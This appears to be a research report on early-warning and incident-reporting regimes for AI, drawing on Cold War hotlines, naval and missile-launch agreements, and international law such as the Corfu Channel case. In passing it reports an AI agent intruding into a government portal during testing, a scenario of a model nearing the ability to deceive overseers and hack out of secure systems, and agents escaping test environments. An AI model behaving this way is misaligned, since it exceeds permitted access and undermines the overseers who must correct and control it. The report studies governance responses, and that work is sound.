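# Warning Systems and Incident Reporting in International AI Governance

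## What is a warning regime, and why might AI need one?

A warning regime is a standing arrangement under which parties must tell one another about defined dangers. The parties agree beforehand what triggers a warning, what it must contain, who receives it and how fast it must arrive. States have run such regimes for decades to cover missile launches, naval manoeuvres, nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where a government would warn others when an AI system reaches a dangerous level of ability, causes serious harm or comes close to causing it. National reporting laws, company policies and an agreement between the United States and China supply parts of such a regime, but no treaty yet combines them.

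Suppose a shipping company in Denmark finds an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking its own actions on computers, intruding in its network. A developer in California built the agent, and it runs on rented servers in Singapore. Danish officials can see little beyond the traffic arriving from Singapore. A criminal may have paid to use the agent, or it may have acted outside the limits of a test its developer was running. A foreign state may also be using it, and could attack the ports next. Officials have hours to choose between a police inquiry, a telephone call to the developer and a military alert, but the records that would show which explanation is correct are in California.

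In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal during an internal evaluation; the company took 84 days to tell the government, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Australia had no reason to treat the intrusion as an act of war, but the danger is greater between rivals. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described a scenario in which one country takes an autonomous system's action for an attack, and automated defences respond before any person has considered the matter.

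### Two kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that, once met, obliges someone to send a warning. Proposals for AI use two kinds.

A capability trigger fires before any harm occurs, when a model reaches a defined level of ability called a capability threshold. Such triggers apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer Anthropic, which defines a capability threshold as a level, fixed in advance, that signals both greater risk under the current safeguards and a need for stronger ones. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under a company policy, crossing such a threshold obliges the company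 to improve its own safeguards. A warning regime would also require it to tell someone outside the company when a model crosses a threshold of this kind.

Testers find out whether a model has crossed the line by running capability evaluations, which check whether it can do a specified dangerous or strategically important task. Developers run most of these themselves. Government bodies that test advanced models, called AI security institutes or AI safety institutes, run others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the approach is attractive because an "if" agreed in advance fixes who must act and how, without anyone having to predict when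 the "if" will come true.

The threshold for a warning should sit well below the level that would justify stopping a project, so that the warning comes before the emergency. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for a significant buffer between what staff at a government-led AI project must report and what would trigger a pause. Chinese and Western scientists reached a similar position at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. Their recommendations, which Gardels reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, include "early-warning thresholds", meaning levels of capability that indicate a model may cross, or come close to crossing, a red line.

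An incident trigger fires when something has gone wrong or nearly has. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, though the exact definition varies from law to law. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform for AI agents that left its database exposed. The paper scores the actual harm at 2 or 3 on a severity scale where 5 is catastrophic, and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 or 5. A regime that counted only actual harm would have missed how serious the event could have been.

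Incident triggers and capability triggers each catch things that the other misses. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which incident reporting alone may come too late. A company's latest model speeds up AI research roughly tenfold, compared with two or three times for the previous generation. Evaluations suggest that the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the safety staff fear that it may soon be able to hack out of the company's secure systems. Because nobody has been hurt, a law that applies only after harm would not require a report. A capability trigger would already have been met, quite possibly a generation earlier, since the older model had scored "high" for autonomy and cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework.

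In the Danish intrusion, by contrast, the agent might fall below every capability threshold and still do damage, because it had the wrong permissions or met a badly defended network. Scholefield and colleagues point out that testers cannot anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm, and that changing the wording of a test can change the result considerably. The IDAIS scientists added that AI systems increasingly interact with one another as well as with users, which may create risks that no test before release would reveal. Incident reports reveal some of the problems that testers did not anticipate.

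Incident triggers can also miss dangerous events, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that a short list of events should require immediate escalation whether or not anyone can show harm: help with such weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief can use to run it), and loss of the developer's control. These are incident triggers, but they work almost as early as capability triggers. The two kinds of trigger also overlap. For example, an agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused an incident and provided evidence of what it can do.

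*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents. Without such reporting, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. That seems right, but for an international warning, the government that receives the report must also alert other governments.

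### Five steps from danger to response

Whatever the trigger, a warning has to pass through the same sequence.

1. Detect: someone notices that a model has reached a certain level, or that something has gone wrong.
2. Judge: someone decides whether the facts meet the trigger.
3. Notify: whoever holds the facts sends them to the right office in time.
4. Pass on: that office gets the warning to the people who can act on it, including those in other countries.
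5. Respond: those people do something useful.

The United Nations uses a similar scheme for floods, storms and other natural hazards. UNDRR's *early warning system*, an entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes four linked components, including official communication of the warning and preparedness to respond, and cautions that a failure in one could cause the whole system to fail. If each of five steps independently had a 90% chance of success, the full chain would succeed only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

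The steps fail in different ways. Detection fails when nobody reads the logs, and judgement fails when the rule is vague or requires facts that nobody has. Gomez and colleagues found these problems with judgement when they applied their own escalation criteria to ten incidents, some real and some constructed. The criteria depended on definitions and the definitions depended on data, so a gap in either carried through to the escalation decision. Nobody can score a harm that has no agreed category, and a harm without a score cannot cross a threshold. Capability triggers have the same weakness. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

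Notification can fail even when employees understand the danger. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some do not know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. They propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and regular interviews with employees at frontier companies. Passing the message on is a separate task, because an office that receives a warning about software may have no authority over the power grid that the software threatens, and no counterpart abroad to call.

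A warning is of little use if the recipient has no plan for responding to it. Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans for specific scenarios, with triggers that activate them, and regular drills to test whether they work. Two years later, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* still found no resource that systematically matched a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities needed to respond to them.

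### Warning and other kinds of control

A warning regime is stronger than transparency reporting but weaker than inspection, and is easily confused with both. Companies publish transparency reports for everyone, usually on their own schedule, and leave out secret information. A warning goes to named recipients by a deadline and can include information that would be unsafe to publish. Inspection gives outsiders the right to go and look, whereas a warning regime relies on whoever already has the facts to report them. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want governments to place resident inspectors in AI companies, modeled on those at nuclear plants.

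Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it proceeds. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of this kind, under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a set size and could halt their development if the risks were unacceptable. Arms limits go further and restrict what a state may possess or do. A warning regime on its own forbids nothing. The Danish government would learn what the agent was and who was running it, but would gain no power over the developer.

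A warning regime is politically useful because it requires less of governments than licensing does. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). A government that will not license models may still agree to exchange warnings about them. Because warning regimes depend on honest reporting, many proposals pair them with some form of inspection or audit.

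### How the idea developed

Warning regimes for AI draw on confidence-building measures from arms control, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, which lower the risk that rivals will misread each other without requiring them to give up weapons. Applying these measures to AI required deciding what to give notice of, and the early choice was computing power. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and used as a proxy for capability. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Academic proposals for international oversight set much lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list one at 10²⁴ FLOP and another at 10²¹, a hundred-thousandth of the American figure. This wide range suggests that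 researchers chose thresholds based more on how many models they wanted to oversee than on where danger begins.

During 2024 attention moved to capabilities themselves. At a summit in Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The states promised only to work towards a shared understanding of thresholds and of good practice once a model reaches them (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). That September, Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) suggested adapting the notice provisions of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a Cold War arrangement between the American and Soviet navies, to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The proposals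 from the IDAIS meeting in Venice that month, summarised in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, covered both incidents and capabilities by having national safety authorities commit to model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.

For a while specialists continued to work on the two separately. The 2025 Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI policy, held one set of closed sessions on red-line thresholds and another on preparedness for serious incidents, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, came closer to an early warning because it asks developers to estimate when they might build models beyond the highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan, as *Frontier Safety Policies for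 AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes.

Governments began to pursue the idea of an AI warning regime seriously in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems in several countries. In September, OpenAI wrote in a post reported by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

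### The nuclear analogy

Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear governance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found recurring reasons for the comparison, including that both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses, could do harm on a global scale, and are subject to great-power rivalry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear frame partly for convenience, arguing that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence and that using several analogies would fragment the argument. These are sensible reasons to use the comparison in a short paper, but they do little to show that it is accurate.

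Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology have several good arguments. Klyman and Piliero accept one similarity, that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. But civil reactors can run without the steps that produce bomb material, whereas the same AI model can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary from 2025, disputes even the similarity in inputs, because chips get smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. It adds that the value of AI rises by degrees, while a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, calls treating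 AI as a class of weapons a category error, and says the official strategies of both the United States and China make it. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from a Stanford security centre, warns that the comparison can reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race.

Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful. It provides vocabulary, widens the range of policies that people will discuss, and lets them learn from earlier failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, collapsed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could meet the same objection.

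The critics' case against the nuclear analogy is weaker for a warning regime, because most of it concerns non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a technology out of other hands. A state can report an accident without controlling the supply of chips. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, but they still borrow their notification proposal from the Cold War. Three differences do matter for a warning regime. First, private companies hold most of the facts. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Second, AI capability grows by degrees, so no single event corresponds to a first nuclear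 test, and negotiators have to choose a threshold and defend it. Third, a neighbouring country has no way to measure when a model crosses a capability threshold inside a data centre, whereas Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced anything.

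## How have rival states warned each other about weapons and military accidents?

The United States and the Soviet Union built their warning system through five agreements between 1963 and 1988. Each later agreement filled a gap in the earlier ones, and several followed a scare.

### The American-Soviet system

The Moscow-Washington hotline came first. The economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed a direct link between the two leaders in 1958, according to Simon and Simon (2017) in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Both governments put forward drafts in 1962 but did not sign an agreement until June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed a fast connection. The link was a teleprinter, not the red telephone of popular legend, because officials feared that a telephone would encourage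 hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains. Operators have tested the system every hour since it was set up, according to *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*.

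Nearly four years passed before a leader used the hotline in a crisis. On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message asking President Johnson to press Israel to stop fighting. The two men had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Both leaders praised the hotline afterwards, but Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. They note that neither leader used it during the three weeks of rising tension before the war. Once the leaders did start writing, they exchanged messages faster than their embassies could keep up, which left little time to gather the information that slower diplomacy might have produced.

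A hotline does not require either side to call. The second agreement, signed in 1971, added duties to notify, which are set out in the U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only where the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so the government with the facts has to judge how the other might react. Each side must also give advance notice of any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may volunteer information or ask for it, so a worried government can ask what happened without accusing the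 other.

The third agreement dealt with ships and aircraft. During the 1960s the US and Soviet navies bumped each other's vessels, flew low over them and practised mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two months later a Soviet bomber making close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the sea off Norway, killing the bomber's crew. Even so, the Soviet Union did not accept the proposal until November 1970. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, ships must keep well clear of each other, and crews may not simulate attacks or shine lights onto another ship's bridge. Each navy must also announce hazardous activities three to five days ahead, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notifications by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026). The two navies meet every year to review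 complaints.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the two navies had nearly 150 warships in the eastern Mediterranean but no serious incident. Relations between the superpowers were already improving, so the agreement between their navies cannot fully explain these results.

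The 1980 review under the Incidents at Sea agreement is better evidence because it took place when relations were terrible. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it could let the Soviets claim a breach and demand a new negotiation. The delegation went, but declined the more extravagant entertainment. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes this episode and quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman's 1983 assessment of the reviews. When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment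 at a review, Lehman said, "those practices stopped", and the Americans changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003), written by a Taiwanese naval commander, attributes INCSEA's success to simple rules, little publicity and the fact that naval officers rather than diplomats drafted the text. Both navies also wanted to avoid damage to their ships.

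### Centres that exchange routine notices

In the autumn of 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted the superpowers to set up centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and help manage crises. The two governments agreed in 1987 to create centres with a narrower purpose, which opened in 1988. The centres exchange the notices that other agreements require, and either side may also send other messages as a display of good will. According to the official history in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement … on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres have no crisis management role. The United States put its centre in the State Department, and the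 Soviet Union put its own in the Ministry of Defence.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. Their figures for 2017 to 2022 add up to about 33,000 notifications exchanged with all its partners, under agreements on nuclear, conventional and chemical weapons. Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours, with a person at each end.

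On 11 September 2001, while the Pentagon's own military link to Moscow was down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required the message, but the centre's line was working and was staffed in Moscow.

The last gap concerned missile tests. The 1971 agreement covered only launches towards the other side, and a notice to mariners has to mark out a danger area without saying that the danger is a missile. By the spring of 1988 American and Soviet negotiators working on a large arms reduction treaty, START, had drafted very similar rules on launch notices. Washington suggested signing those rules separately, as a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988) explains. The two governments signed about two weeks later. The full text is in the U.S. State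 Department's *Agreement … on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, and its main terms are short:

- The trigger is any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction.
- The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.
- It must go through the risk reduction centres at least 24 hours in advance.
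- It stays valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender need not report a cancellation or a delay within that period.

Following these terms takes very little judgement, since nobody has to decide whether a launch is dangerous or how the other side might take it. The terms also protect secrets, because the sender can give the location of a submarine launch as a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to declare. A government that skipped a notice would run a high risk of getting caught, because the other side watches for launches with its own warning systems.

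### Warnings that failed

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket to study the upper atmosphere. They had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that remain unknown. Russian radar crews therefore saw a rocket they had not been told about, and officers mistook it for an American missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes with military leaders considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" for ordering a strike.

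The 1988 agreement did not apply because Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a strategic missile. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible because the centre was in the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to tell the radar station.

The scare added to the case for a more ambitious system. In 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share information from their early-warning systems, and in June 2000 the two countries signed a memorandum to open a joint data exchange centre in Moscow. It would have run day and night with 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support staff. The centre would have combined detections from both countries' sensors, starting with American and Russian launches and later adding those of other states.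 A second memorandum that December called for notices before and after a much wider range of launches.

The centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues trace the failure to disputes over funding, liability, taxes and missile defence, which the new Bush administration put ahead of joint risk reduction. Talks under President Obama made little progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The joint centre gave either side many more reasons to stall than the 1988 agreement had, because it required a building, foreign officers on Russian soil and a flow of sensitive data. Under the 1988 agreement, each government only had to send a few lines about its own launches through an existing office.

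The delay also affected the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 under which about 150 states promise notice of ballistic missile and space launches. China, Pakistan and North Korea have never joined. The United States held back its notices while it waited for the joint centre. Russia started sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing its part. In 2010 the United States promised notices for its space launches and for the "majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Efforts to get more states to give notice continue, and *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches* reports a joint call for at least 24 hours' notice.

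By 2022 India and Pakistan had several arrangements for warning each other. Their military operations chiefs had shared a hotline since 1971. A 2005 agreement required 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement dealt with accidents involving nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of an accident anyway. India could still have used its hotlines after the launch, but it did not, and it acknowledged the launch publicly 48 hours later. Alberque and colleagues write that some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India fired the missile on purpose, as a provocation or a test. A prompt call might not have convinced them, but the two-day silence made it harder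 to believe that the launch was an accident.

### A line for cyber incidents

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to computer networks. Their agreement let each side use the risk reduction centres to ask about a cyber incident that seemed to come from the other's territory. It also set up a telephone line between senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin, and regular exchanges between the two countries' computer emergency teams. Such a line would suit a case like the imagined Danish intrusion.

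The best-known use came in October 2016, when Obama warned Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the warning among the agreements, apparently as a use of the leaders' hotline, while American press reports at the time said it went through the cyber channel at the centres. Either way, the warning was about a deliberate operation, and sending it through a channel meant for clearing up accidents gave Russia no new reason to comply.

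The cyber channel also carried few messages. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre handled 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, including those under a separate arrangement among European and North American states. One notification under that arrangement was about the SolarWinds attack, a large intrusion into American networks discovered in 2020. The volume may be low partly because cyber incidents are not scheduled. A government can report the planned date of a missile test, but when it finds an intruder it has to decide whether to reveal what it knows.

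### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a leaders' hotline in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and further lines for space and cyber security in 2015, but calls have often gone unanswered.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, telephoned senior Chinese officials but got no answer, although a hotline between the two countries' leaders had existed for almost three years.

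Two decades later, little had changed. In August 2022 China cut off defence contacts after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister that day, but China declined. According to Alberque and colleagues, China refused senior military contact until Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, apart from two calls over the defence link.

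The rules of the defence link partly explain this. A caller must give 48 hours' notice except in an emergency, and the Communist Party insists on political control over direct contact with the Americans, so an officer cannot simply answer. The Pentagon says China treats military contacts as a reward to grant or withhold. China's government replies that Washington creates crises and then asks for help in managing them. Alberque and colleagues also note a Chinese worry that better safety measures would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China. That worry is reasonable, since a navy that trusts the emergency line may sail closer. But refusing to answer after a collision does not keep ships and aircraft apart, and it leaves the other side uncertain.

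American officials have also been reluctant, repeatedly rejecting calls for an Incidents at Sea agreement with China. In 2011 the head of the US Navy argued that the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions were enough. Pedrozo agreed, partly because Chinese civilian agencies and fishing boats did most of the harassing, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound them.

The United States and China have had some successes. Their militaries used the defence link for senior calls in 2018, and China initiated one for the first time in 2019. In September 2024 China notified the United States and several other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. A crisis communications working group first met in 2020. China cancelled its later meetings, but the two sides revived the group in 2024.

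The group met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post. In September the two governments had promised to speed up work on a crisis communication memorandum, which is separate from their planned channel for AI incidents. The Pentagon said the officers had discussed ways to exchange information promptly, but gave no details of any agreement.

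### What survives in 2026

The wider system of American-Russian arms control has collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped carrying it out in early 2023, and the United States kept sending notices on its own until June of that year.

The 1988 launch agreement is still in force, as is a 1989 agreement that requires at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that both countries were still giving notice of launches, and that Russia did so at least 24 hours ahead, according to Reuters' *Russia, US warn each other about planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles* (2024). In November 2024 Russia warned Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The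 two governments keep most compliance information confidential, so outsiders must rely on statements like these. Alberque and colleagues note that neither side has accused the other of breaking the launch agreement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is also still in force, although its fiftieth anniversary in 2022 passed without celebration because of the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 the American and Russian militaries agreed to restore contacts between senior commanders that had lapsed before the invasion.

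These surviving agreements require little and are separate from the larger treaties. If the negotiators had left the launch rules inside START in 1988, the rules might have ended when the treaties did. The centres have fared less well, since New START accounted for about 40% of the American centre's traffic in 2022 and all of those messages have ended. The two-hourly tests keep the line working, but the staff have much less to send.

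### Why some channels get used

According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, someone has to pick up a message, pass it to the right agencies and do so quickly. The Norwegian notice did not reach the right agencies, and nobody in Beijing picked up the American calls. These requirements do not explain the Indian failure, because India's operations chief never placed a call. A senior official has to decide to use a hotline, usually when the facts are unclear and the news is embarrassing. Staff at a risk reduction centre can send notices without a senior official's decision, because both governments have approved the formats in advance.

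Regular use of a hotline matters too, because a government loses little by ignoring one that carries no daily business. South Korea and China opened lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but reportedly used them only a handful of times, and never to rehearse a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association. North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South for almost two years from February 2016.

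The design of the office does not deserve all the credit, though. Washington and Moscow had frightened each other badly before they built theirs, and rivals who want to avoid an accident will exchange more messages and also take more care. China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009, so its officials can run such a system when their leaders want one. A staffed office with regular work makes warnings easier to send and receive, but it does not make governments want to exchange them.

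Narrow triggers also miss some incidents. Governments comply with them because they reveal little and leave little room for argument, but the Norwegian rocket and the Indian cruise missile both fell outside the rules on launch notices. An AI agreement that required notice only of planned tests would have the same weakness. The 1971 agreement partly addresses this by giving each side the right to ask about an unexplained incident. However, the Cold War agreements give no guidance on getting the answer from a private company, because the missiles and warships they covered belonged to the governments that signed.

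## How have nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks been reported across borders?

The rules on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks go further than the Cold War agreements because they require a government to report events that it did not cause and may not control, such as a leak at a private company's reactor or a new virus in a city market. Most of the rules are in a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents and in the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. Both agreements build on an older, more general duty to warn.

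### The general duty to warn

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters that earlier sweeps had apparently made safe. The explosions killed 45 officers and sailors, according to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Nobody proved who had laid the mines, and the judges found the evidence too weak to support Britain's allegation that two Yugoslav warships had done it with Albania's connivance. They still held Albania responsible because it had known about the mines and had not warned anyone.

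The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) held that Albania should have told shipping in general about the minefield and warned the British ships as they approached. The court based this on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. How much Albania had to do depended on how much time it had. A general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before, but Albania still had time to warn the ships directly, because a lookout post reported them at about one in the afternoon, almost two hours before the first explosion.

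The duty depends on what a state knows, and the court did not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But it allowed the injured state to rely on circumstantial evidence, because the other state controls the territory where direct proof would be found. In a test on the Albanian coast, naval experts ran a motor boat without lights past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers on shore saw and heard it. The mines would have taken at least two hours to lay, and the nearest was only 500 metres from the shore, so the court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

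This is awkward for AI, because a company usually holds the facts. In the imagined Danish intrusion, the American government could truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the agent. The judgment narrows that excuse a little, because a state that receives such a question cannot simply plead ignorance and may have to explain what it did to find out. However, Denmark could not go and collect the evidence itself. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence, and the court ruled unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A court would probably rule the same way against a government that broke into servers in Singapore to copy the logs.

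In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote a fuller set of rules for dangerous but lawful activities. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). It covers activities with a high probability of causing significant harm abroad, and also those with a low probability of causing a disaster. Two of its duties correspond closely to the two kinds of AI trigger:

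- Article 8 applies before any harm. If a risk assessment shows a danger to another state, the government must send that state the assessment and the technical information behind it, and wait up to six months for a response before it authorises the activity.
- Article 17 applies in an emergency. The government must notify the states likely to suffer "without delay", and give them all the relevant information it has.

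In its commentary, the International Law Commission interprets "without delay" as immediately upon learning of the emergency. Under Article 11, a worried state that has not been notified can request notice if it documents its reasons. The government holding the information may withhold national security and industrial secrets, but should still describe the general risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. The same rule would be workable for AI developers, who could describe what a model can do without handing over its weights.

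The articles are difficult to use for AI for two reasons. First, they are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). Second, they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". According to the commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. Storing explosives qualifies because they could blow up by accident. An AI agent copying Danish shipping records almost certainly does not qualify, and it is doubtful whether one switching off a Danish port would.

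Lawyers who write about AI have mostly turned to broader principles. Verfassungsblog (2024) applies the Corfu Channel obligation to AI weapons, to hold a state responsible when nobody can attribute the weapon's act to it directly. A commentary in Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology without amendment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) combines the human right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible. From these it derives an obligation on states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, although it acknowledges that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle remains in dispute.

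An obligation to regulate AI is different from a duty to warn about it. The Corfu Channel judgment is the better foundation for a duty to warn, since it already covers a government that knows of a danger on its territory and has time to warn others. But it doesn't specify how soon, in what form or to whom the warning must be sent, so nuclear and health officials had to negotiate those details.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 Convention

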